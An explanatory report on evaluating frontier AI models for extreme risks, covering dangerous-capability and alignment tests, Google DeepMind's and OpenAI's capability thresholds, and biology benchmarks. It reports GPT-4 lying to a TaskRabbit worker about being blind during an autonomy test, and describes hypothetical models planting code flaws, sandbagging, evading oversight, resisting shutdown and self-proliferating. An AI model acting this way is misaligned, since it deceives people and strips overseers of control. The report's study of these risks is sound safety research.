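# Evaluating frontier AI models for extreme risks: methods, results and limits

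## Where the research agenda came from and what it set out to test

Evaluations for extreme risks test frontier AI models for abilities and tendencies that could contribute to catastrophic harm. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, which in practice means the newest large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The feared harms include AI help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Developers do much of the testing themselves, sometimes with outside groups, and the results are meant to inform their decisions about whether to train a model, release it or guard it more closely.

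Developers routinely tested language models for racial and gender bias, toxic output, false statements and the recitation of copyrighted text well before anyone tested them for catastrophic risks. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observed that very few existing tests addressed harm on the largest scale, and they proposed a new class of tests that would. The 21 authors included employees of three rival developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a group that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend), at policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal.

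### Which harms count

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model, such as tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Disruption of the social and political order also qualifies, but for this they give examples instead of a figure, including a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and publics and governments losing power on a wide scale. This part of the definition is much harder to build a test around. People who disagree about how many an attack would kill are still estimating the same quantity, but there is no agreed way to measure how much public discourse has eroded.

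Frontier models get special attention because they do well at a wider range of tasks, which creates more ways to cause harm, and because researchers understand new models least. The authors note in a footnote that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause mass harm, so an assistant that helped such a group past the step where it usually fails would matter a great deal.

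The research agenda excludes two kinds of harm. The first is structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. An example is a slow shift of bargaining power from workers to the owners of AI systems. Testing a model reveals less about these risks because much of their cause lies outside the model. The second is harm from incompetence, such as a medical model misreading scans, which is excluded because ordinary accuracy and robustness tests already suit that problem. The agenda covers misuse, where a person uses a model's abilities to cause harm, and misalignment, where the model uses them harmfully without anyone intending it.

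### Ability and tendency

The new tests fall into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm. An alignment evaluation measures whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully.

Suppose two coding assistants, A and B, can both find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them. When a programmer asks for a code review, A reports each flaw it finds and does nothing else with it. B, given the same job, plants a subtle flaw in the code so that it can be exploited later. Both get the same score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Only an alignment evaluation could distinguish them, and only if it included a situation in which B plants a flaw.

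A criminal could still use Assistant A to attack a hospital's network. Whether it would comply is also an alignment question, because Shevlane and colleagues want alignment evaluations to cover resistance to malicious users. The other behaviours they want covered are pursuing long-term goals that neither developer nor user supplied, seeking power, resisting shutdown, and colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

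The authors expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Testers can also try only a tiny share of the prompts that users will later try, and a model that recognises a test might give whatever answers get it released. Early testers mostly started with capability. Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that alignment was not yet good enough to be a significant factor in keeping models safe.

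On the capability side, Shevlane and colleagues name nine abilities and describe the list as non-exhaustive.

| Dangerous capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in hardware, software or data, exploit them, and operate inside a network without detection |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect, keep track of what to withhold, pass as human |
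| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards untruths, and get them to act as they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan for an actor to gain and use political influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, help build new ones, or contribute to discoveries that make novel weapons possible |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles, including in unfamiliar settings |
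| AI development | Build or improve AI systems with dangerous abilities, or speed up the people who do |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart; know facts about itself and its surroundings |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, rent computing power and run other AI systems |

Most of these are offensive skills. Situational awareness threatens nobody directly, but it would help a misaligned system evade oversight. The table leaves out general skills such as browsing the internet or understanding text, although nearly every capability in it depends on them.

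They thought the worst cases would combine several abilities, but that the model would not need to have them all. A diagram in Shevlane (2023), *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the summary that Google DeepMind posted on 25 May, shows that the user can supply a missing ability or outsource it to hired workers or another AI system. The combined abilities then cause harm through misuse, a failure of alignment, or both.

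*Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of that assumption, a developer cannot answer a worrying capability result by pointing out that the model behaves well or that most customers are honest. Good alignment results can support a later argument for deployment, but even then the paper calls for very strong controls against misuse. The rule is cautious, which was reasonable when nobody could demonstrate alignment with much confidence. It leaves a gap, though, because if users can supply what the model lacks, whether its abilities are enough depends on who the users are. A trained chemist, for example, needs far less from a model than an amateur does.

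### What the results were for

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform decisions at every stage of a model's lifecycle. Before a large training run, a developer would test earlier and smaller models to try to forecast what the larger one could do. It would then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were concerning enough, the developer should delay or pause the run, find out why the problem arose, and change the training method or settle for a weaker model. A footnote advises developers not to promise customers or investors that a particular model will ship on a particular date.

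Before release, the results would go into a risk assessment of whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. The authors favoured releasing the model in stages, increasing its exposure to the outside world as evidence of its safety accumulates. Testing would continue after release, since users find new applications and developers update their models. They added that even internal use, for example as a coding assistant for the company's own AI researchers, could call for testing beforehand. Barnes went further, wanting developers to pass a safety evaluation before they build a much larger model, because use within a laboratory could be almost as risky as public release.

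The other two uses are transparency and security. For transparency, developers would report worrying findings to one another and to regulators, share risk assessments before release, publish scientific results, and demonstrate dangerous behaviour to policymakers who might not follow a technical paper. For security, a model with dangerous abilities would need stronger protection against insiders, outside attackers, and the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues suggest measures such as isolating the model from the systems around it, restricting its network access, monitoring its behaviour, and being able to disable it quickly.

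Three groups would test a model. Developers' own staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders, and the authors saw no substitute for their work. Outside researchers would also get access, probably through an interface that lets their software send requests to the model, and could explore it or test for specific properties. Independent auditors would judge whether the model is safe to deploy, or contribute to that judgement. The authors conceded that this auditing was under-developed. They called the whole scheme an ambitious blueprint, and some of its strictest elements, such as a regulator's or auditor's approval for a risky training run, were meant for a time when governance had matured.

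### What a good set of tests would look like

No single test could support decisions like these, so most of the design criteria apply to a whole portfolio of tests. The portfolio should cover as many plausible threat models as possible. A threat model describes how an actor with a particular capability could cause harm. For example, a small group could use a model's scientific advice to make a pathogen, then release it. Barnes said her team developed concrete tests by imagining the easiest way an AI system could take power, isolating the hardest steps, and turning those steps into tasks.

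The tests should also reveal hidden abilities through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. Barnes described how her team watched a model fail, considered whether slightly different tools would have helped it succeed, supplied those tools and tried again. Sometimes a person chose the most promising of several outputs, or corrected a made-up fact, to see whether the model could then finish the task. These methods were partly a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour), which the team could not do on GPT-4 at the time.

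Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, ideally within each test, so that scores would change well before a model became dangerous. A test that every model fails until one suddenly passes gives little warning. They also asked for a mix of automated tests and tests with human participants or judges, and for deliberate searches for bad behaviour. They wanted developers to test a model with and without the tools and filters that surround it in a product, and at several points in its development, because safety training can mask the underlying model's abilities. Some tests should make sense to people with little technical background, and all should be safe to run.

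Other criteria were closer to research goals. The authors wanted evaluators eventually to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and to rule out that a model was deliberately appearing safe in order to pass. They offered no method yet for ruling out such deception. They also warned that evaluation would not catch every risk and that testing carried its own hazards.

### The tests that existed in 2023

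The available tests were few and rough compared with that specification. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe it. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, the weapons experts found that GPT-4 shortened some research by several hours compared with ordinary search engines, without loss of accuracy. They also found many of its answers too vague or too faulty to use. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. The results of such probing depend heavily on what each expert thinks to try, and OpenAI said it was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

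Google DeepMind's work on manipulation included a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead a human conversation partner, who does not know the aim, into saying a particular word. Scoring is simple because the person either says the word or does not. However, the game tests only a small part of manipulation, since getting someone to say "giraffe" is very different from getting them to act against their interests. OpenAI later adapted the game for its o1 models, according to TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, an online overview of such tests. The documentation page *MakeMeSay* describes OpenAI's version as a 30-turn conversation in which a second AI system plays the human. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it then measures a model's success against another model rather than a person.

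The most developed work came from Barnes's team, ARC Evals, now called METR. (It still tests models before release, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.) ARC Evals tested self-proliferation, which requires an agent, a model that uses tools to complete a task in steps rather than only answering questions. The software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called the scaffold.

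For GPT-4, ARC's scaffold let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. OpenAI reported that it was ineffective at this. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 produced a useful lie in the middle of a task, but it was not operating on its own. Barnes said that a person carried out its browsing commands because the team had no good way to connect it to the internet. OpenAI also noted that it had hand-picked the examples in its report. ARC had neither the final version of GPT-4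 nor permission to fine-tune the versions it had, so OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need more experiments.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published a fuller account at the end of the year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. At every step, the model received the goal and a history of what it had done, optionally wrote out its thinking, and named its next action. The scaffold carried out the action and added the result to the history. A human overseer watched, intercepted anything that might affect real people, and graded the attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.

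A model with this ability, which Kinniment and colleagues call autonomous replication and adaptation, can make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. Their definition is narrower than self-proliferation in the 2023 list of nine capabilities because it does not require the model to break out of its developer's control. They left out escape deliberately because a model would not need to escape if its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen, and they wanted a threshold that still limits the risk in that case.

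They chose 12 tasks, ranging from searching a computer's files for a password to carrying out an email attack on a consenting student and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. Each task was meant to be easier than surviving and spreading autonomously. A system that could do that should manage most or all of the tasks, so an agent that fails many of them is probably far from being able to. Success on all 12 would have been harder to interpret, since it would not have proved that an agent could survive and spread under messy real-world conditions.

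The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something went wrong. In the email attack, an agent that used GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions and researched a different person with the same name as the target. It also refused to continue ten times, about 6% of its actions. The overseers overrode these refusals because they were measuring what the agent could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

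Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. They did not extend that conclusion to the underlying models, because better scaffolds or fine-tuning, even for a quite different purpose, could produce a much more capable agent from the same model. They also did not think the tests gave good assurance about a next generation of models trained with, for instance, a hundred times the effective computing power, unless developers ran tests partway through training.

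## How a feared harm is turned into a capability threshold

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, but their rule leaves open how much ability is enough. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each tried to settle this in advance by publishing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

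### From a threat to a test

Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a regional electricity company and demand a ransom. The gang can already write convincing emails, rent servers and move money. A model would have to supply the two abilities the gang lacks: finding an unknown flaw in the company's software, and getting from the office computers to the control systems unnoticed.

Google gives the plainest description of this step. It analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to complete one of them. If the threshold listed everything an attack takes, including money laundering, a model could give a criminal gang all it lacked and still fall short of the threshold. But a threshold that required only the ability to write convincing emails would catch nearly every chatbot.

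The minimal set depends on who is attacking, so some thresholds specify the type of attacker. Google assumes attackers with low to medium resources in its threshold for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI assumes a novice with a basic technical background in the lower of its two biological thresholds. This partly closes the gap in the 2023 rule, but neither company specifies the attacker in its cyber thresholds.

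A threshold also needs a baseline. Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, ten releases could each look harmless but together give a criminal gang all the help it needed. Under both frameworks, the companies compare their models with rival models later, when they decide how strong their safeguards have to be.

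The last step is to find proxy tests for the threshold, because developers can't let a model try to black out a region to see whether it could. They use practice networks, exam questions and similar tasks instead. OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

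OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European Union law, that such scores are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. As with Kinniment and colleagues' 12 tasks, success proves less than failure, because an agent that breaks into a practice network might still fail against the electricity company, whose staff would notice and respond.

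The companion document also casts some doubt on how closely the capability thresholds are derived from the size of the harm. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe once thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The companion document, following the law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet its two upper tiers for cyberattacks repeat the wording of OpenAI's two existing cyber thresholds almost exactly. If OpenAI had derived the capability thresholds from the harm, they should have been lower in the companion document, where the minimum economic damage is over a hundred times smaller. Experts probably judged directly what sort of hacking ability would be alarming, rather than working it out from the harm figures.

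### Google DeepMind's levels

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model may, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google gives no figure for "severe". In version 3.1 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. The levels cover four domains. Three concern misuse, and the fourth combines misalignment with machine-learning research and development (ML R&D).

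| Domain | Level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm |
| | CCL | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber | CCL | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
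| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | CCL | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically and substantially enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| ML R&D and misalignment | TCL | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| | CCL, acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
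| | CCL, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost |

Most of the misuse entries specify an amount of harm rather than an ability. The cyber CCL does not mention unknown flaws, a particular kind of target or a degree of independence from human operators. If Google has a minimum set of hacking abilities in mind, the published threshold does not include it. The threshold will therefore not go out of date when attackers change their methods, but an outsider who saw every test score could still not work out whether a model had crossed it.

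A model reaches the acceleration CCL only after people have used the model to speed up AI research, so no test beforehand can establish that the CCL has been reached. Google therefore looks at its own rate of progress as well as at test results. It argues that this is reasonable in ML R&D because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. For misuse, by contrast, it assumes that attackers may try much harder than the assessors did to draw out a model's abilities, and it concludes that those tests have to be conservative.

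Google mainly uses early warning evaluations, each built around one of the threat scenarios and meant to show how close a model is to a TCL or CCL. Because Google does not assess its models continuously, a model could pass a CCL between full assessments. Google therefore sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each CCL. How much earlier is a matter of judgement, and Google can base the threshold on expert opinion as well as scores. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

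When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the CCL, bring in outside experts "as needed", and write a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but it can also consist of moving the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. Moving the threshold is sensible if the original one was too cautious, but the company decides whether it was, and the company would also bear the cost of the safeguards.

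A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company, although Google can waive this for a small group of trusted testers. For later versions, two conditions must both hold before it repeats the full assessment:

- The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

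Google staff check each version after a round of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable product). They consider its size, origins, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and they may rerun a light version of the early warning evaluations. A version that has become much better at programming might need a full assessment if the previous one was already close to the cyber CCL, while one that has become much better at summarising documents would not. The weakness of this check is that general benchmarks could miss a narrow gain in a dangerous skill. Google also counts versions as the same model when their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a model can go through a good deal of further training after one full assessment.

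Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is immature. Thresholds like these make that almost unavoidable, because deciding whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. Testing the model can inform only the estimate of how many would succeed.

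### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI is replacing its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, the company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. This followed an attack by the company's own models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite and noted that most of the framework dated to 2023.

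OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. When it rated another model Critical in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still gave the definition from April 2025. OpenAI's practice has changed in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. The delay matters because in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but version 2 was still in force when Astra, the first model it rated Critical, arrived.

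Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The attack on the electricity company illustrates each criterion.

- **Plausible.** There has to be a causal path from the model to severe harm, such as the gang's route into the control systems.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
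- **Severe.** At least one threat model has to reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A single ransom would not qualify, but a long blackout across a country might.
- **Net new.** The gang could not already do this at the same scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

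Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories. The last criterion excludes most slow social harms, much as the 2023 agenda set aside structural risk. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from this version of the framework, arguing that it does not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

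Requiring measurability makes sense, since a threshold that nobody can test for would be little use in a release decision. But it means that even a severe danger can get weaker treatment because it is hard to test. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a second group, the Research Categories, for which it promises to develop better threat models and tests. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that ARC Evals looked for in GPT-4, is also in the group.

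The other three Research Categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without direction), undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use). These could weaken the tests and safeguards that the Tracked Categories depend on. If a model sandbags, OpenAI proposes to find a test that overcomes this, or else to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do.

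Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm "with no ready precedent".

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
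| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

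A model can meet the cyber definition of Critical in either of two ways. The first is for a model with tools to find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working exploits. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws of every severity level, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but it does not have to attack anyone. The second is for the model to devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. This might not involve a zero-day if the model found an original way to combine stolen passwords with a supplier's legitimate access.

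The definition is more specific than anything in Google's cyber CCL, but much of it still needs interpreting. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", or how different a strategy has to be to count as novel. Its shorter explanation, in *Path to Astra*, describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than no human intervention. A model whose operator approved the plan and stepped in twice would fit the explanation but not the definition. The looser wording may only be a simplification for general readers, but it changes the condition that separates a powerful tool from an independent attacker.

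Before release, OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations on every model the framework covers and collects the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of the company's leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators, expert testers or laboratory studies. The group considers indicative scores but is not bound by them, and OpenAI calls its finding a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

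OpenAI may reassess a model whose abilities have not changed if the conditions of its release have changed, for example because customers can now fine-tune it or download its weights. This is a useful difference from Google's rules, which tie a repeat of the full assessment to a gain in capability.

### One attack under both frameworks

The electricity company in the earlier example might be a hardened target, with up-to-date software, control systems separate from the office network, and staff who watch for intruders. In that case, four imaginary models would fare differently under the two sets of rules.

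A model that explains published flaws and drafts scripts for familiar attacks would not reach either company's threshold. The gang could find most of this with a search engine.

The next case is an agent that can break into an ordinary, reasonably well-run business from start to finish, as often as the gang likes, but would probably fail against the electricity company. OpenAI would still rate it High, because it removes the shortage of skilled people that limits how many attacks the gang can run. It would reach Google's CCL only if those smaller attacks added up to severe harm. Google has a TCL for weapons that covers cases somewhat short of that, but it has none for cyber.

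The third model cannot run an attack, but its advice helps a skilled team break into the control systems and black out the region. Google's CCL concerns uplift, the extra success people have with a model's help, so this model would reach it if the added expected harm were severe. Under OpenAI's definitions, the model would not be Critical, because people carry out the attack, but it might be High. Both examples in the definition of High involve automation, though the wording allows for other ways of removing a bottleneck.

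Only the fourth, which finds and exploits unknown flaws in many such companies by itself, is clearly Critical. By then it would almost certainly have passed Google's CCL as well, and Google has no higher cyber level.

So OpenAI could rate a model High while Google places it below the CCL, without either company making a mistake, and the same evidence would lead to different duties. At High, OpenAI requires strong security while it develops the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development regardless of release plans. As of April 2025, OpenAI had defined the Critical level but had not specified these safeguards, and it said it would halt further development at that level until it had.

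Google asks for misuse safeguards at its cyber CCL only before external release, not for internal use or further development. It does expect security meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups from stealing the weights. It recommends nothing stronger because it thinks automated defence and social adaptation could lessen the effects of a theft, and because tighter security would slow innovation. If the fourth model were still inside the laboratory, OpenAI's cyber rules would restrict its developers much more than Google's. Google's rules on ML R&D and misalignment could also apply to it, since they cover high-risk internal uses.

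Google has the advantage of an alert threshold, which gives a formal warning before a model reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL). OpenAI has no equivalent and commits only to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

### Who decides that the line is in the right place

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside the company has to agree. Google's corporate governance bodies likewise review its framework at least once a year. Relying on internal review is a more serious limitation here than it would be for an ordinary test, where outsiders could at least check the score. A developer could run every evaluation honestly and still miss a danger because its threat model assumed the wrong attacker.

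*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, described the structure as more sensible than the original's but expressed moderate concern about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cyber. It also called the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. It suggested basing shared limits mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. To go past the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably.

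Setting a limit of this kind doesn't require a scenario about a gang and an electricity company, or an estimate of deaths, so rival developers might agree on it more easily, provided they also agreed on which text to use. It would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to model. But general ability is a poor guide to particular skills. A model with modest general ability but heavy training in hacking could stay below the limit and still give the gang the two abilities it was missing.

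## Question-and-answer tests of biological and chemical knowledge

General ability is a poor guide to particular skills, so developers test dangerous skills separately. For biological and chemical weapons, they usually begin with written questions, which are cheap, safe and easy to repeat on each new model. OpenAI now rates even small models High in this area, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models it released in July (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

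### How experts write and score the questions

Evaluators first split a threat model into stages. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI used five stages for a biological attack: forming the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Specialists then write questions about the points where an untrained person would probably get stuck.

A test question about making a pathogen, published with its correct answer, would reveal part of the instructions for making it. Question writers therefore ask about substitutes, such as a harmless relative of the dangerous organism or a step that weapons work shares with ordinary research. Evaluators usually keep the more sensitive question sets private.

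The format of a question affects the score a good deal. Suppose a question describes a student who tries to copy a gene from a tomato plant and gets nothing. A multiple-choice version might offer four explanations, so a guesser would be right a quarter of the time. A multi-select version might list six statements and give the point only for marking all six correctly, which a guesser would manage once in 64 attempts. An open-ended version gives no options, and a human or another AI model grades the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the score also depends on the grader.

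Experts take the same test to provide a baseline, which depends heavily on which experts take it and how the evaluators combine their answers. For one set of questions on hands-on know-how, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while experts reaching a consensus scored 80%. A model that scored 70% would therefore score higher than most individual experts but lower than the consensus.

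### Two academic benchmarks

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A consortium of academics and technical consultants, led by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wrote its 3,668 four-option questions. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 408 chemistry and the rest cybersecurity. The writers tested knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge or closely related to it, and removed anything sensitive. They reasoned that a model that knows this material probably knows the hazardous material too.

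GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly. The main results compare models with the 25% expected from guessing, not with human experts, so it is hard to tell what level of human expertise GPT-4's score reflects. Li and colleagues also used the questions to test a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The method cut a small open model's biology score from about 64% to 31%.

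The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's score left little room for later models to improve, and those models may have been trained on the questions, which are public. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) nor SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists it among the tests used.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built a harder test with the Center for AI Safety and academic partners. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes its 322 multi-select questions, which combine text with images and concern laboratory work that has gone wrong. Many depend on things virologists learn at the bench and seldom publish. Götting and colleagues did not release the full set to the public.

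Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. Strict scoring helps explain the low average, because one mistake among a question's several answer choices loses the whole point. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in the experts' own fields.

By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was close to it at the top of SecureBio's chart. The chart lists the expert baseline as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that gives models fewer shortcuts to the answer, which is some evidence that its original score did not come mostly from exploiting the format.

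### The companies' own question sets

OpenAI lists eight biology tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released in October 2026. Four of them appear to be for assessing the High threshold, which concerns help for novices. The descriptions and expert scores below come mostly from OpenAI's 2025 cards.

| Test | What the model has to do | What it stands in for | Point of comparison |
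|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix a published procedure into which the writers have put a serious error | Rescuing standard laboratory work | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures from scientists' own laboratories | Practical know-how missing from the literature | Expert at the 80th percentile 36.4% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions written with Gryphon Scientific | Specialist knowledge a novice would lack | Indicative threshold 80% |
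| Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting | Pick every correct statement about a failed virology experiment | Advice from an experienced virologist | Average expert 22.1% |

The other four tests resemble research more than an exam. One involves predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still package DNA. These tests are probably meant to help assess whether a model has reached the Critical threshold, which partly concerns help for experts.

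Judging by their titles, none of the eight is a chemistry test, although OpenAI's category also covers chemical weapons. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and that it treats them as indicators for the whole category. A model could therefore become much more useful to a chemical weapons maker without any of these scores changing.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, but it refuses fewer questions, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions on the biorisk knowledge test and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. When each model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts was scored, GPT-Rosalind-6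 got 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3%. Because the two models have the same weights, the 15-point gap reflects what each version would answer, not what the underlying model knew.

To account for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3%, just under the 80% indicative threshold, to 85.0%. After the adjustment, it passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for High. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out. OpenAI's method is more cautious, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Leaving them out would be fairer if the model refused at random, but it probably refuses the questions closest to real weapons work. Readers can't safely compare one organisation's scores with the other's.

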